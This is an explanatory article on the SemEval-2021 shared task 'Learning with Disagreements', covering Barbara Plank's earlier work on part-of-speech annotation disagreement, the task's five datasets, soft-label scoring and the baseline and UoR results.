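# Barbara Plank and the SemEval-2021 shared task "Learning with Disagreements"

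## What the shared task was and what Plank contributed

SemEval-2021 Task 12, "Learning with Disagreements", was a public competition in machine learning from data whose human labellers disagree. It belonged to SemEval, a long-running series of shared tasks in computational semantics, the branch of language technology concerned with meaning. The series grew out of Senseval, which began in 1998 and tested whether programs could pick the right sense of an ambiguous word. The organisers of a shared task publish training data, hold back the answers to a test set and fix the scoring in advance. Anyone can then train a system and submit its predictions. Because all entrants use the same data and scoring, their results can be compared directly, which is often not true of results from separate papers.

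Barbara Plank, a specialist in natural language processing (the computer processing of human language), was one of the organisers. She was then at the IT University of Copenhagen and had been publishing on disagreement between labellers since 2014. It is not obvious how much of the competition was based on her work, and explaining this requires a few terms.

### Five annotators and one word

The models in the competition learn from examples that people, called annotators, have labelled (this photograph shows a deer, this word is a noun). *Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021), a survey that Plank co-wrote, describes how large projects organise this work. Often two or three experts label each item, and a further step settles their differences. The result is a single gold label, which later users of the dataset treat as correct. Because experts are expensive, many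 projects now use crowdsourcing, in which large numbers of people, mostly non-experts, label items for small payments or while playing an online game. This is quicker and far cheaper, and it leaves each item with several labels that may conflict.

If five annotators label the part of speech of "stone" in "stone lion", three might choose noun and two adjective. Majority voting reduces these votes to noun, and the dataset then no longer distinguishes the word from one on which all five agreed. The alternative is to keep all five votes, called unaggregated labels. They can be used to compute a soft label, which is a probability distribution over the possible labels. The simplest soft label gives each tag its share of the votes, here 0.6 for noun, 0.4 for adjective and 0 for every other tag. The gold label can differ from the majority vote, since an expert may well have chosen adjective.

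The choice of label changes what a model learns. For each word the model puts out a probability q for every tag, and training adjusts the model so as to lower a penalty, most often the cross-entropy between a target distribution p and the model's own:

penalty = −Σ p(tag) · log q(tag)

With the majority label as the target, p is 1 for noun and 0 for the rest. A model that gives noun a probability of 0.99 gets a penalty of 0.01 (using natural logarithms), and one that gives it 0.6 gets 0.51, so training pushes the model towards certainty. With the soft label as the target, a model that gives 0.99 to noun and 0.01 to adjective gets a penalty of 1.85. A model that gives exactly 0.6 to noun and 0.4 to adjective gets the lowest possible penalty, 0.67. Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues call this the soft loss approach in *A Case for Soft Loss Functions* (2020). They adopted it from Joshua Peterson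 and colleagues, who had used it in 2019 to train an image classifier.

A 3 to 2 split is not necessarily worth reproducing. If two of the five annotators clicked on the wrong tag, a model trained on the soft label learns their mistake. But if "stone" really falls between the two categories, majority voting discards accurate information. Plank had worked on the empirical question of which happens more often well before the competition.

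### Aim, organisers and timetable

By 2020 researchers had developed several ways of using disagreement but had hardly compared them. Some researchers dropped the items on which annotators disagreed. The CrowdTruth project weighted items in training according to how much people disagreed. Plank, with Dirk Hovy and Anders Søgaard, kept the gold label and added information about disagreement, and others trained directly on the unaggregated labels. According to *SemEval-2021 Task 12*, the report on the competition (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021), nobody had yet tried the methods from computer vision on language, or the methods from language on images. The organisers wanted a single testing framework for both fields, so they brought together five datasets, three of language and two of images. They also supplied a ready-made base model for each dataset so that entrants could concentrate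 on handling disagreement rather than on building a stronger network.

The SemEval site lists nine organisers for the task, including Plank. Alexandra Uma, Massimo Poesio and Silviu Paun were at Queen Mary University of London, Tommaso Fornaciari at Bocconi University, Tristan Miller at the Austrian Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence, Jon Chamberlain at the University of Essex and Edwin Simpson at the University of Bristol. Anca Dumitrache worked in industry in the Netherlands. All the organisers except Paun co-authored the report.

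The organisers scheduled the trial data for release on 31 July 2020 and the training data for 4 September. In the practice phase, entrants trained on the crowd's labels and could upload predictions for an unlabelled development set up to 999 times. For the official evaluation, which ran from 10 to 31 January 2021, they received the development set's labels and the unlabelled test items. The organisers at first allowed each entrant ten uploads, to keep people from tuning their models to the test set, but later raised the limit to 999 to encourage more attempts. They kept the data and scoring open to researchers after the competition and published their report at the SemEval workshop in August 2021.

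### Plank's part

Plank is sixth of the report's eight authors, and the report does not list what each of them did. The organisers included at least one maker of each of the three language datasets. Poesio, Chamberlain and Uma had worked on the dataset about whether a phrase introduces something new or refers back to something already mentioned, Simpson and Miller on the one about humour, and Plank on the one about parts of speech. The two image datasets came from outside the team. It is reasonable to guess that organisers looked after the datasets they knew.

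There is stronger evidence for what her earlier work contributed, although one set of labels is credited inconsistently. The part-of-speech data are tweets that Kevin Gimpel and colleagues tagged in 2011 and a crowd later tagged again. In the task report, Uma and colleagues credit the crowd's tags to Plank, Hovy and Søgaard's 2014 paper, *Linguistically debatable or just plain wrong?* In the survey, which came out four months after the report, Uma and colleagues credit "Hovy et al. (2014)" but write in the next sentence that Plank and her co-authors collected the labels.

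Both attributions lead to Hovy, Plank and Søgaard, so the data are their joint work whichever paper is cited. *Experiments with crowdsourced re-annotation of a POS tagging data set*, also from 2014, describes the collection in detail (POS stands for part of speech). The "debatable" paper describes the same 177 annotators and 14,619 words more briefly and refers readers elsewhere for the details. The paper to cite for the crowd's tags is therefore *Experiments*, which has Hovy as first author and Plank as a co-author.

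Workers on the platform Crowdflower saw one word in bold with two words on either side and picked one of twelve tags from a menu. They had a few example words for each tag and no other guidelines. To take part they first had to tag four test words correctly, and they earned five cents for every ten words. Hovy and colleagues wanted to know whether lay people could do this job. They concluded that they could, because taggers trained on the crowd's labels, merged into one per word, were on average only about 2.6 points less accurate than taggers trained on expert labels. Here they were interested in merging the labels well, and the same three authors argued for leaving them unmerged in the companion paper at the same conference. Whether or not the labels are merged, part of the disagreement in these data may come from the narrow window, since a worker who sees five words of a tweet has less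 context than someone who reads all of it.

#### Debatable or wrong

In the companion paper, Plank and colleagues asked whether annotators disagree at random. They had people with linguistics degrees tag newspaper text, transcribed speech and tweets without guidelines, and collected 500 sentences or tweets of each kind tagged by two annotators. They then counted how often annotators confused each pair of tags. The same confusions appeared in all three kinds of text: adjective or noun in "stone lion", preposition or particle in "get out", pronoun or determiner in "my house", adjective or adverb in "see you later". Rank correlations for the different kinds of English text were between 0.64 and 0.87, where 1 means that two lists of confusions have the same order of frequency.

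The crowd's disagreements followed much the same pattern. The main difference was that lay annotators seldom confused numerals with anything else. Their correlation with the experts was lower, though, at 0.49 for newspaper text and only 0.29 between English tweets and French social media. Random errors would not produce even that much correlation, but "the same places" describes the experts among themselves better than it describes the experts and the crowd.

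A pattern can also come from a common mistake, so Plank and colleagues tried to separate errors from hard cases. They searched a section of newspaper text for identical strings of words in which the same word had different tags in different places. Three annotators with doctorates in linguistics then judged, for 440 pairs of competing tags, whether each tag was plausible in its context. About 20% of the conflicting tags turned out to be errors, or less than 2% of all tags in the text. Plank and colleagues also showed ten of the hard examples to nine linguistics faculty members, who were unanimous on only two.

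This is good evidence that a large part of tagging disagreement is legitimate, but it does not transfer directly to the competition's data. The 20% comes from newspaper text and the judgement of trained linguists. The authors did not run the same check on the crowd's tags for tweets, which probably contain more plain mistakes.

#### Weighting errors by how often people make them

If some confusions are reasonable, a model should perhaps suffer less for them in training. Plank, Hovy and Søgaard (2014), in *Learning part-of-speech taggers with inter-annotator agreement loss*, turned that thought into an algorithm. Two annotators tagged each of 500 tweets, using their own judgement. From the results the authors built a table of how often one annotator's tag met a different tag from the other, and for every pair of tags they took the mean of the two directions as the confusion probability. The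 weight for an error is then

weight = 1 − P(annotators confuse the gold tag with the predicted tag)

The learner is a perceptron, an algorithm that updates its parameters only when it predicts the wrong tag. Each update moves the parameters towards the features of the gold tag and away from those of the predicted tag. The weight multiplies the size of that update.

Suppose the table has 0.24 for "first annotator adjective, second noun" and 0.16 for the reverse (invented numbers, large enough to show the effect). The confusion probability is their average, 0.20, and the weight is 0.80. When the model predicts noun where the gold label is adjective, the loss and the resulting correction are therefore four-fifths of their usual size. If noun and verb have a confusion probability of 0.01, mistaking a noun for a verb brings 0.99 of the usual loss and correction. The model is thus penalized less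 for an error that people also make than for one they hardly ever make.

This method differs from soft-loss training in two ways that matter for the competition. The model still learns from a gold label, and the weight depends on the pair of tags, not the individual word. Every confusion of noun with adjective gets the same discount, whether the word is "stone" or one that all annotators would tag without hesitation. The advantage is that the method needs only a small sample with two opinions per word, while soft labels need several opinions on every item in the training data.

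The gains were small. With the paper's standard settings, accuracy rose from 82.7% to 83.6%, from 83.8% to 84.3% and from 82.7% to 83.3% on three sets of tweets from outside the training sources. The new tags also helped slightly in chunking (dividing a sentence into phrases). In recognising names, results improved on two test sets and got slightly worse on a third. A cruder version, which weighted each error only by the agreement on the gold tag and ignored the model's prediction, did much worse than the unweighted learner on two tests with tweets from the training sources. The organisers of the 2021 task cited the method as one of those that prompted the competition, but did not run it as a baseline.

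#### The tagger and the later papers

The competition's base model for part-of-speech tagging follows the design in another of Plank's papers, *Multilingual Part-of-Speech Tagging with Bidirectional Long Short-Term Memory Models* (Plank, Søgaard and Goldberg, 2016). Their tagger is a neural network that reads a sentence in both directions, so its prediction for a word can draw on the words on either side. It also reads each word character by character, which helps with rare words. Plank and her colleagues tested it on 22 languages and released the code. The competition's version adds attention, which lets a network give more weight to some parts of its input than to others. That version comes from the 2020 paper on soft loss, in which Uma and colleagues describe the tagger as their own implementation, "inspired by" the 2016 one, so it may not use any of the original code.

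In the 2016 paper, Plank and colleagues also ran a small test in which they corrupted the training tags. Their network lost accuracy at about the same rate as an older statistical tagger until more than 30% of the tags were wrong, and after that it lost more. In the tweet data, the crowd's majority tag differs from the expert's on about a fifth of the words, which is below that threshold. However, artificial corruption may not affect taggers in the same way as the patterned disagreement of real people.

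Three joint papers from 2020 and 2021 connect this earlier work with the competition. In the 2020 soft-loss paper, Uma and colleagues, with Plank fifth of six authors, extended the method of Peterson and colleagues from one image dataset to a second one and to part-of-speech tagging. The organisers then made it one of their baselines. In *Beyond Black & White* (2021), Fornaciari, Plank and colleagues kept the gold label as the main target and had the network predict the soft label as a second task. *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021), a position paper by Basile, Fell and colleagues, argued that test sets as well as training sets should preserve disagreement. Its eight authors, including Plank, are listed alphabetically. It named the soft-loss paper among the studies that had led to the shared task.

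## The five datasets and the two scores

The organisers looked for datasets that had several labels per item, were large enough to train a modern network and differed in who did the labelling and how. The five they chose also differ in why people disagree, which affects what a model can learn from the disagreement. In the table, the splits and mean numbers of labels come from the task report by Uma and colleagues. The medians and the accuracy of majority voting come from Uma and colleagues' survey, which covers all the datasets except humour and splits some of them differently.

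| Dataset | Question | Annotators | Labels per item: mean (median) | Training / development / test items | Majority label matches gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | Which of 12 parts of speech is this word? | 177 paid workers | 16.37 (5) | 8,300 / 3,000 / 3,100 | 79.7% |
| Phrase Detectives | Does this noun phrase introduce something new or refer to something already mentioned? | 1,741 game players | 11.87 (10) | 86,900 / 4,200 / 5,200 | 89.5% |
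| Humour | Which of these two short texts is funnier? | 272 paid workers | 5 (5) | 9,916 / 1,086 / 7,000 | – |
| LabelMe | Which of 8 kinds of outdoor scene is this? | 59 paid workers | 2.5 (3) | 5,000 / 2,500 / 2,500 | 76.9% |
| CIFAR-10H | Which of 10 animals and vehicles is this? | 2,457 paid workers | 51.1 (51) | 7,000 / 1,000 / 2,000 | 99.2% |

### Why the annotators disagree

The mean of 16.37 labels per word in the tweet dataset is misleading, because most words have exactly five. But 946 words have far more, and the mean can be that high only if nearly all 177 workers labelled each of them. These words make up less than 7% of the dataset but have about 70% of its labels. Uma and colleagues suppose in their survey that these words were tutorial items. That seems hard to reconcile with the fact that Hovy and colleagues, who collected the labels, mention a pool of only 20 test words.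 The 946 words may also be why the survey gives the workers' average accuracy as 93% in one place and 68% in another.

For 1,497 words, about a tenth of the total, no worker chose the gold tag. Hovy and colleagues traced most of these cases to a few confusions. For example, most workers tagged colons and ellipses as punctuation, but the gold tag is "other". Workers also tagged "my" and "your" as pronouns, where the gold tag is determiner. It is hard to call it a mistake to tag a colon as punctuation. Agreement with the gold tags therefore partly measures whether people know the experts' conventions, and even professional annotators agree with one another on only about 90% of words in this task.

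Phrase Detectives is an online game in which players decide what the phrases in a document refer to. The organisers used only the simplest part of the answers, whether a noun phrase is new or old. *UoR at SemEval-2021 Task 12* (Osei-Brefo, Markchom and Liang, 2021), by entrants from the University of Reading, gives the example "The cat ate the rat. Thereafter the dog ate the cat." The first "The cat" should be new, but one of two players marked it as old. Replying to Ryan Stark's *Questions about SemEval-2021 Task 12* (2020), a thread on the participants' mailing list, Alexandra Uma confirmed that players could label the same phrase more than once and said that the organisers had kept every answer. Counting only one answer per player reduces the mean number of answers per phrase from 11.87 to 7.01.

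The Phrase Detectives players vary much more in reliability than the workers in the other datasets. Majority voting gives each vote the same weight and matches the gold label on 89.5% of phrases. Statistical models that estimate each player's reliability and give less weight to unreliable players reach about 98%. On the tweets, the same models score within half a point of majority voting. Much of the disagreement in Phrase Detectives must therefore consist of errors that a model can detect from a player's record, while most of the disagreement in the tweets does not.

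Some of the disagreement arose because a program picked out the phrases for the players and sometimes got the boundaries wrong, as when it offered "most of all by her grandmother" as a noun phrase. Uma and colleagues examined a sample of the full game data and found that such interface problems caused most of the disagreement. Experts labelled only 45 of the 542 documents, and the organisers used all 45 for the test set, so no entrant could train on gold labels for this question.

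The humour dataset's gold ranking comes from workers' judgements rather than experts'. Simpson, Do Dinh and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting Humorousness and Metaphor Novelty with Gaussian Process Preference Learning*, started from 4,030 short texts, of which 3,398 were jokes (mostly puns) and the rest proverbs and aphorisms. They put each text into 14 different pairs and asked five workers per pair which text was funnier, if either. They then ranked the texts by the share of comparisons each won minus the share it lost. One of the top texts was "Money is the Root of All Evil. For more info, send $10." A ranking from one worker per pair correlated at 0.81 with the full ranking, and one from four workers at 0.99, so five seem to be enough.

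Since these data were already public, the organisers built a new test set of 1,000 puns in 7,000 pairs, again with five workers judging each pair. In the notes to their data release, Uma and colleagues say the gold ranking comes from many redundant crowd judgements. A high hard score on humour therefore means that a system agrees with the crowd's overall ranking. That ranking can contradict the vote on a particular pair, because a joke that loses one comparison by three votes to two may still win most of its others.

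LabelMe is a collection of outdoor photographs. Filipe Rodrigues and Francisco Pereira had crowd workers sort 10,000 of them into highway, inside city, tall building, street, forest, coast, mountain and open country. These categories overlap. A city street with a tall building fits three of them, but the workers could choose only one. Where the gold label is "street", the majority chose "inside city" 26% of the time. When Uma and colleagues merged the eight categories into three (coast, built-up places, and countryside including forest and mountain), agreement between the majority and gold labels rose from 77% to 95%. Most of the apparent errors therefore come from the overlap between categories. However, no photograph has more than three labels, so the data are a poor guide to how people in general would divide on any one photograph.

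For CIFAR-10H, Joshua Peterson and colleagues collected about 50 labels for each of 10,000 images, only 32 pixels on a side, and removed workers who were right less than 75% of the time. Almost everyone agrees on most of the images. When people disagree, it is usually because they cannot make out what the picture shows. The object is still, for example, either a cat or a deer, so one answer is correct even if half the workers miss it. This differs from the disagreement about "stone lion", where two tags may both be defensible.

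### The hard score and the soft score

The hard score compares the model's top label with the gold label. For each class k, such as noun, precision is the share of the model's "noun" predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of true nouns that the model finds. F1 combines the two, and the class-weighted version averages the results in proportion to the number of items in each class. In its standard form, with n(k) gold items of class k out of N in total, the calculation is

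F1(k) = 2 · precision(k) · recall(k) / (precision(k) + recall(k))

hard score = Σ (n(k) / N) · F1(k)

If a model labels every word a noun in a set of six nouns and four adjectives, it is right on 60% of the words. Its F1 is 0.75 for nouns and 0 for adjectives, and its hard score is 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. Plain accuracy penalizes a model less for ignoring the smaller class.

The soft score takes no account of the gold label. It is the cross-entropy that soft-loss training minimises, here averaged over the N test items i, with p for the soft label and q for the model's prediction:

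soft score = −(1/N) Σ Σ p_i(k) · ln q_i(k)

The inner sum runs over the classes and the outer one over the items. For the 60/40 split on "stone", a prediction of 99/1 has a cross-entropy of 1.85 and one of 60/40 has 0.67, as before, but noun is the top label in both, so the hard score treats them as equal. The two scores can also rank predictions in opposite orders. If noun is the gold tag, a prediction of 40/60 has the wrong top label, but its cross-entropy is 0.75, less than half that of the 99/1 prediction, which has the right one.

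Cross-entropy has no upper limit, and it is infinite if the model gives a probability of zero to a label that some annotators chose. In the survey, Uma and colleagues replaced such zeros with 10⁻¹², so a prediction that put all its probability on labels nobody had chosen scored 27.63. A few overconfident errors can therefore dominate a model's average.

### Three ways to make a soft label

The soft score depends on how the organisers turned votes into a distribution, and they did this in three ways.

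They used plain proportions of the votes for humour and CIFAR-10H. With about 50 votes per image, this is a sensible estimate of how a crowd would divide, but it is rough with five votes, and any label nobody picked gets a probability of zero.

For the tweets and LabelMe they used softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into probabilities. If n(k) is the number of votes for label k, then

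p(k) = exp(n(k)) / Σ exp(n(j))

where the sum runs over all the possible labels j. A label with no votes has exp(0) = 1 in the numerator, so it still gets a small share. Uma and colleagues illustrate the difference with the word "this" in a tweet about a "spoof out of Dallas". One worker each called it a noun, a pronoun and an adjective, and two called it an adposition (the class that includes prepositions). The gold tag is determiner, which nobody chose. With proportions, adposition gets 0.4, each of the other three chosen tags 0.2 and determiner 0. With softmax, adposition gets 0.31, the other three 0.12 each, and determiner about 0.04, as does every other tag without a vote. The gold tag is at least no longer impossible, although it is no more probable than "numeral".

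Softmax works on raw counts, so its effect depends on how many votes an item has. Three votes for noun and two for adjective become 0.54 and 0.20, with the remaining 0.27 spread over ten tags that nobody picked. On LabelMe, if three workers all choose "coast", the soft label gives coast only 0.74, and if a photograph has a single label, that label gets 0.28. With many votes, softmax almost removes disagreement. A tweet word on which 177 workers split 95 to 82 would have a soft label of 0.999998 for the winning tag.

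For Phrase Detectives, the organisers used MACE, a model that Dirk Hovy and others published in 2013. It treats both the correct answers and each annotator's reliability as unknown. It starts with a guess at the answers and estimates how often each annotator labels without regard to the item ("spamming"). It then uses those estimates to revise the answers, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. The output includes a posterior for each item, which is the probability of each answer given all the labels and the annotators' estimated reliability.

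This can differ greatly from a vote count. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a player who is right 95% of the time answers "old", and two players who are each right 55% of the time answer "new". If both answers were equally likely beforehand and the players err independently, the probability of "old" is 0.93, while its share of the votes is 0.33.

Proportions describe how people voted, while the MACE posterior describes how uncertain one should be about a single correct answer, which MACE assumes exists. On Phrase Detectives, MACE removes most of the disagreement. The average entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is from 0 (all on one label) to 1 (evenly spread), falls from 0.38 with proportions to 0.09 with MACE. That is reasonable if most of the disagreement is error, but a model that scores well against the MACE distributions has learned something other than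 the spread of the players' opinions.

Uma and colleagues used a mixture because they trained models on each kind of soft label and, for each dataset, kept the kind that gave the best accuracy against gold labels. Softmax beat proportions by about one point on the tweets and on LabelMe, and MACE beat proportions by about two points on Phrase Detectives. This is an odd way to choose the target for a score meant to do without gold labels. It also meant that an entrant who trained on plain proportions for the tweets was training a model to predict a different distribution from the one used in the soft score.

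### What counts as a good soft score

A soft score of 1.7 is excellent on LabelMe but poor on CIFAR-10H, because the best possible score differs between datasets. When a model reproduces every soft label exactly, q equals p and the cross-entropy equals the entropy of p, which is above zero whenever the soft label gives more than one answer some probability.

The survey's average entropies give a rough estimate of this lowest possible score. They are scaled from 0 to 1, so multiplying them by ln K, the largest entropy possible with K classes, puts them on the scale of the soft score. This gives about 1.58 for LabelMe (0.76 × ln 8), 0.16 for CIFAR-10H (0.07 × ln 10), 0.97 for the tweets and 0.06 for Phrase Detectives. These are averages for whole datasets, and the test sets may differ a little.

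An uninformed model that gives each of K classes the same probability has a cross-entropy of ln K on every item, however the annotators voted. That is 2.48 for the twelve tags, 0.69 for the two-way questions in Phrase Detectives and humour, 2.08 for LabelMe and 2.30 for CIFAR-10H. A model can score worse than this if it is often confident in labels that few annotators chose.

The gap between the scores of a model that knows nothing and a perfect model is therefore only about 0.5 on LabelMe, but more than 2.1 on CIFAR-10H. The minimum on LabelMe is high mostly because of softmax rather than disagreement among the workers. If the labels were plain proportions of the votes, their average entropy would be 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, not much more than on CIFAR-10H. Few photographs have enough votes to show disagreement, and with so few votes, softmax spreads probability over categories that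 no worker chose.

This also complicates any overall ranking. Uma told Stark that the entrant with the best average score across all the tasks would win. If entrants' soft scores are simply averaged, a dataset where the scores vary widely affects the ranking more than one where they are close together.

In the survey, Uma and colleagues added a measure without this problem, the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It compares both distributions with their midpoint m = (p + q)/2:

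JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ p(k) · ln(p(k)/m(k)) + ½ Σ q(k) · ln(q(k)/m(k))

Jensen-Shannon divergence is zero when the model matches the soft label and never more than ln 2, about 0.69 (or 1 with logarithms to base 2). For the 60/40 soft label, a prediction of 99/1 gets 0.14 and a prediction of 60/40 gets 0. The fixed range makes results from different datasets easier to compare, and with base 2 a hard and a soft score could share one scale. The survey also kept cross-entropy, partly because it is widely known and partly because a narrow range can make the results of different models look alike. The survey predicts that the two measures will rank models in much the same order. The competition itself used only cross-entropy, which the third edition, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), replaced with other distances.

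## What the baselines and the one submitted system achieved

More than 100 groups signed up for the competition, but only one submitted predictions for the official evaluation. That team, UoR, consisted of Emmanuel Osei-Brefo, Thanet Markchom and Huizhi Liang from the University of Reading. According to the task report by Uma and colleagues, two other groups said they had not submitted because they could not devise a new method of learning from a crowd. The organisers also remarked that they had not needed to limit uploads, since the difficulty of the task was enough of a deterrent.

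Two groups' reasons do not account for the other hundred or so, many of which may never have meant to compete. Software was another obstacle. UoR wanted to add their method to the organisers' language models but ran out of time, because those models were written in PyTorch and UoR's code in Keras, a different software library. The second edition drew more interest, producing 13 papers from entrants, according to *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2023). Because the 2021 competition had only one entrant, the organisers had nobody to rank, and most of what it shows about training methods comes from their own baselines.

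### Training on the soft label

The organisers trained four of the five base models twice on the same votes, once with the majority label as the target and once with the soft label. In soft-loss training, the network computes a number z(k) for each class k of an item, and softmax turns these numbers into the predicted distribution q. The penalty is the cross-entropy between the soft label p and q. The training program calculates how each network parameter affects the penalty and adjusts them all slightly to reduce it. It repeats this for batches of items, usually over several passes through the data (epochs). At test time the network receives items without any votes.

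The two targets can pull the network in opposite directions. With softmax and cross-entropy, the effect of z(k) on the penalty has a simple form:

∂penalty / ∂z(k) = q(k) − p(k)

Suppose the network gives "stone" a probability of 0.7 for noun, 0.2 for adjective and 0.1 for all other tags together. If the target is the majority label, subtracting the target from the prediction gives −0.3 for noun and +0.2 for adjective, so training raises the number for noun and lowers the one for adjective. With a soft label of 0.6 for noun and 0.4 for adjective, the differences are +0.1 and −0.2, so training lowers the number for noun and raises the one for adjective, although noun is still the most probable tag in the target.

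The base models were quite different. For Phrase Detectives, the organisers combined parts of two published systems, one for linking phrases that refer to the same thing and one for classifying phrases as new or old. For LabelMe, they passed the photographs through VGG-16, an image network already trained on other pictures, and then through a small network with one hidden layer of 128 units. For CIFAR-10H, they used ResNet-34, a much deeper image network.

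The humour model does not fit the comparison because it learns from the workers' pairwise judgements and allows for noise in them, so the organisers ran only one version. It uses Gaussian process preference learning, the method Simpson and colleagues had used to rank the original jokes. The model gives each text a funniness score based on its words and their frequencies. The further apart two scores are, the higher the probability it assigns to the higher-scoring text being funnier.

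### The official results

The scores in the table come from the task report. The last column repeats the soft score of a model that gives every class the same probability.

| Dataset | Hard: majority voting | Hard: soft loss | Hard: UoR | Soft: majority voting | Soft: soft loss | Soft: UoR | Soft: uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 0.753 | 0.767 | 0.125 | 2.263 | 1.084 | 2.331 | 2.48 |
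| Phrase Detectives | 0.906 | 0.928 | 0.474 | 0.397 | 0.273 | 0.830 | 0.69 |
| LabelMe | 0.806 | 0.833 | 0.784 | 2.833 | 1.691 | 1.769 | 2.08 |
| CIFAR-10H | 0.646 | 0.698 | 0.769 | 2.610 | 1.052 | 0.827 | 2.30 |

| Dataset | Hard: base model | Hard: UoR | Soft: base model | Soft: UoR | Soft: uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 0.557 | 0.513 | 0.728 | 3.697 | 0.69 |

Soft-loss training beat majority voting on both scores in all four datasets where the organisers ran both. The better soft scores are unsurprising because this training minimises cross-entropy with the soft label. The better hard scores are more interesting because neither kind of training used gold labels. The models trained on soft labels still matched the gold labels more often, by between 1.4 points on the tweets and 5.2 on CIFAR-10H.

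On LabelMe and CIFAR-10H, the majority-voting models had worse soft scores than a uniform guess. They were good at picking the right class but far too confident when they picked the wrong one. On CIFAR-10H, the model misclassified roughly 35% of the images. If those images account for nearly all of its soft score, their average penalty was about 7.4, equivalent to giving the crowd's answer a probability of 0.0006.

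Soft-loss training removed most of this overconfidence. It closed about nine-tenths of the gap between a uniform guess and a perfect score on the tweets, nearly four-fifths on LabelMe, two-thirds on Phrase Detectives, and a little under three-fifths on CIFAR-10H. The perfect scores here are rough minimums derived from the survey's entropies.

The gains in hard score are less clearly due to disagreement itself. On Phrase Detectives, the organisers' scores match those in the survey, where the soft label was the MACE posterior. MACE gives less weight to unreliable players, so the soft-loss model was trained on cleaner labels as well as probabilities. In the survey, Uma and colleagues got an equally good hard score by training on MACE's single most probable label. The 2.2-point gain on this dataset is therefore better evidence for weighting players by reliability than for keeping their disagreement.

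The softmax labels for LabelMe leave some probability for every category, so training on them discourages overconfidence even when the workers agreed. Label smoothing, which moves a little probability from the target class to all the others, has a similar effect and needs only one label per item. The organisers did not test majority labels with smoothing, so it is hard to tell how much of the 2.7 points came from the workers' differences. This is also true of the tweets, but less so, because most words have five votes and softmax smooths the labels less.

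CIFAR-10H has neither problem, because its soft labels are plain proportions of the votes. It also showed the largest gain. Its majority labels are nearly all correct, so the votes cannot have helped much by correcting wrong labels. They may help by showing which classes an image resembles. If a fifth of the workers take a blurred cat for a deer, the network can learn from the soft label that the picture looks somewhat like a deer. The gain on CIFAR-10H is the best evidence in the table for the organisers' main finding, but Uma and colleagues give only one figure per model and no measure of how much it varies between training runs. This matters most for the small difference on the tweets.

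All the humour results are poor. If each answer is correct about half the time, random guessing gets a hard score of about 0.5, and the base model reached 0.557. Its soft score of 0.728 is slightly worse than a model would get by rating both jokes in every pair as equally likely to be preferred. Uma and colleagues describe the base model as a strong baseline and the state of the art on this dataset, but it could barely predict which joke people would prefer in the new test set of puns.

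### The crowd layer

Soft-loss training takes no account of who cast each vote. Rodrigues and Pereira (2017), in *Deep Learning from Crowds*, proposed a method that does, and UoR used a version of it on three datasets. During training, an extra layer at the end of the network turns the network's distribution q into a separate prediction for each annotator r. In the version for classification, every annotator has a matrix W(r) with one row and one column per class:

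prediction for annotator r = softmax(W(r) · q)

The program compares this prediction with the label the annotator gave and skips annotators who did not label the item. It then adjusts both the matrices and the network underneath. After training, the program removes the crowd layer and uses the network's own output q as the prediction for new items.

A worker who calls most adjectives nouns might, to use invented numbers, have a matrix whose first row, for answering noun, is (3, 2) and whose second, for answering adjective, is (0, 1). If the network gives a word 0.1 for noun and 0.9 for adjective, the layer computes 3 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.9 = 2.1 for noun and 0.9 for adjective. Softmax turns these into 0.77 and 0.23. The layer therefore predicts that this worker will answer noun, and when the worker does, training does little to change the network's own prediction that the word is an adjective.

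This flexibility means the network could swap two classes in its own output while every matrix swaps them back. It would predict the annotators' labels just as well, but its own output would be useless once the layer was removed. Rodrigues and Pereira therefore advise against giving the layer more parameters than it needs. They also initialize each matrix as the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere), and so start from the assumption that every annotator is basically reliable. The method also assumes that random or hostile annotators are not the vast majority.

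The crowd layer also serves a different purpose from soft-loss training. Rodrigues and Pereira treat the network's output as an estimate of one true answer, and the annotators' labels as distorted versions of that answer. The method doesn't directly train the output to match the spread of votes, so there is no particular reason to expect a good soft score.

UoR changed the method slightly. Osei-Brefo and colleagues write that they applied softmax to the crowd's responses before training on them. According to Uma and colleagues, UoR also combined the penalty from the crowd layer with one computed from the network's own output.

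### UoR's win on CIFAR-10H

UoR beat the baselines on only one dataset, CIFAR-10H, with a system that had no crowd layer. They trained it on majority labels but replaced ResNet-34 with WideResNet, which has fewer but much wider layers. They also trained it with sharpness-aware minimisation, which Foret, Kleiner and colleagues introduced in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020).

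A large network can fit its training data with many different settings of its parameters, and some of these work better on new data than others. Suppose two settings both have a training loss (the average penalty) of 0.10, but a tiny change in the parameters raises it to 0.90 in one case and only to 0.15 in the other. Ordinary training has no preference between them. Sharpness-aware minimisation favours the flatter one, because it minimises the worst loss L within a small distance ρ of the current parameters w:

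minimise over w: max L(w + ε), where the length of ε is at most ρ

Finding the exact worst point would take too long, so the procedure approximates it. It finds the direction in which the loss rises fastest, takes a step of length ρ that way, and computes the correction that would lower the loss at the new point. It then applies that correction to the original parameters. Each update therefore takes about twice as much computation as usual. With WideResNet and heavy data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), Foret and colleagues cut the error on the standard CIFAR-10 test from 2.2% to 1.6%. They also found that the procedure is about as robust to wrong training labels as methods designed to handle them.

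The scores in the competition are much lower because entrants had only 7,000 training images, compared with 50,000 in the standard version. UoR published the results of several variants:

| System on CIFAR-10H | Hard score | Soft score |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, majority labels | 0.631 | 2.831 |
| WideResNet, majority labels | 0.716 | 1.116 |
| WideResNet, majority labels, sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.769 | 0.827 |
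| WideResNet, crowd layer | 0.443 | 1.929 |

The wider network raised the hard score by 8.5 points, and sharpness-aware minimisation added another 5.4. In the organisers' runs, switching from majority labels to soft labels added 5.2 points. The best soft score on CIFAR-10H came from a model trained without any information about disagreement.

This is possible because the workers agreed on most images, so a model can get a good soft score by choosing the right class and not being too confident when it is wrong. A better network helps with that even if it has learned nothing about which images people disagree on. UoR did not combine their network with soft labels. Uma and colleagues suggested trying the network with soft-loss training or the crowd layer, since the gains might add up.

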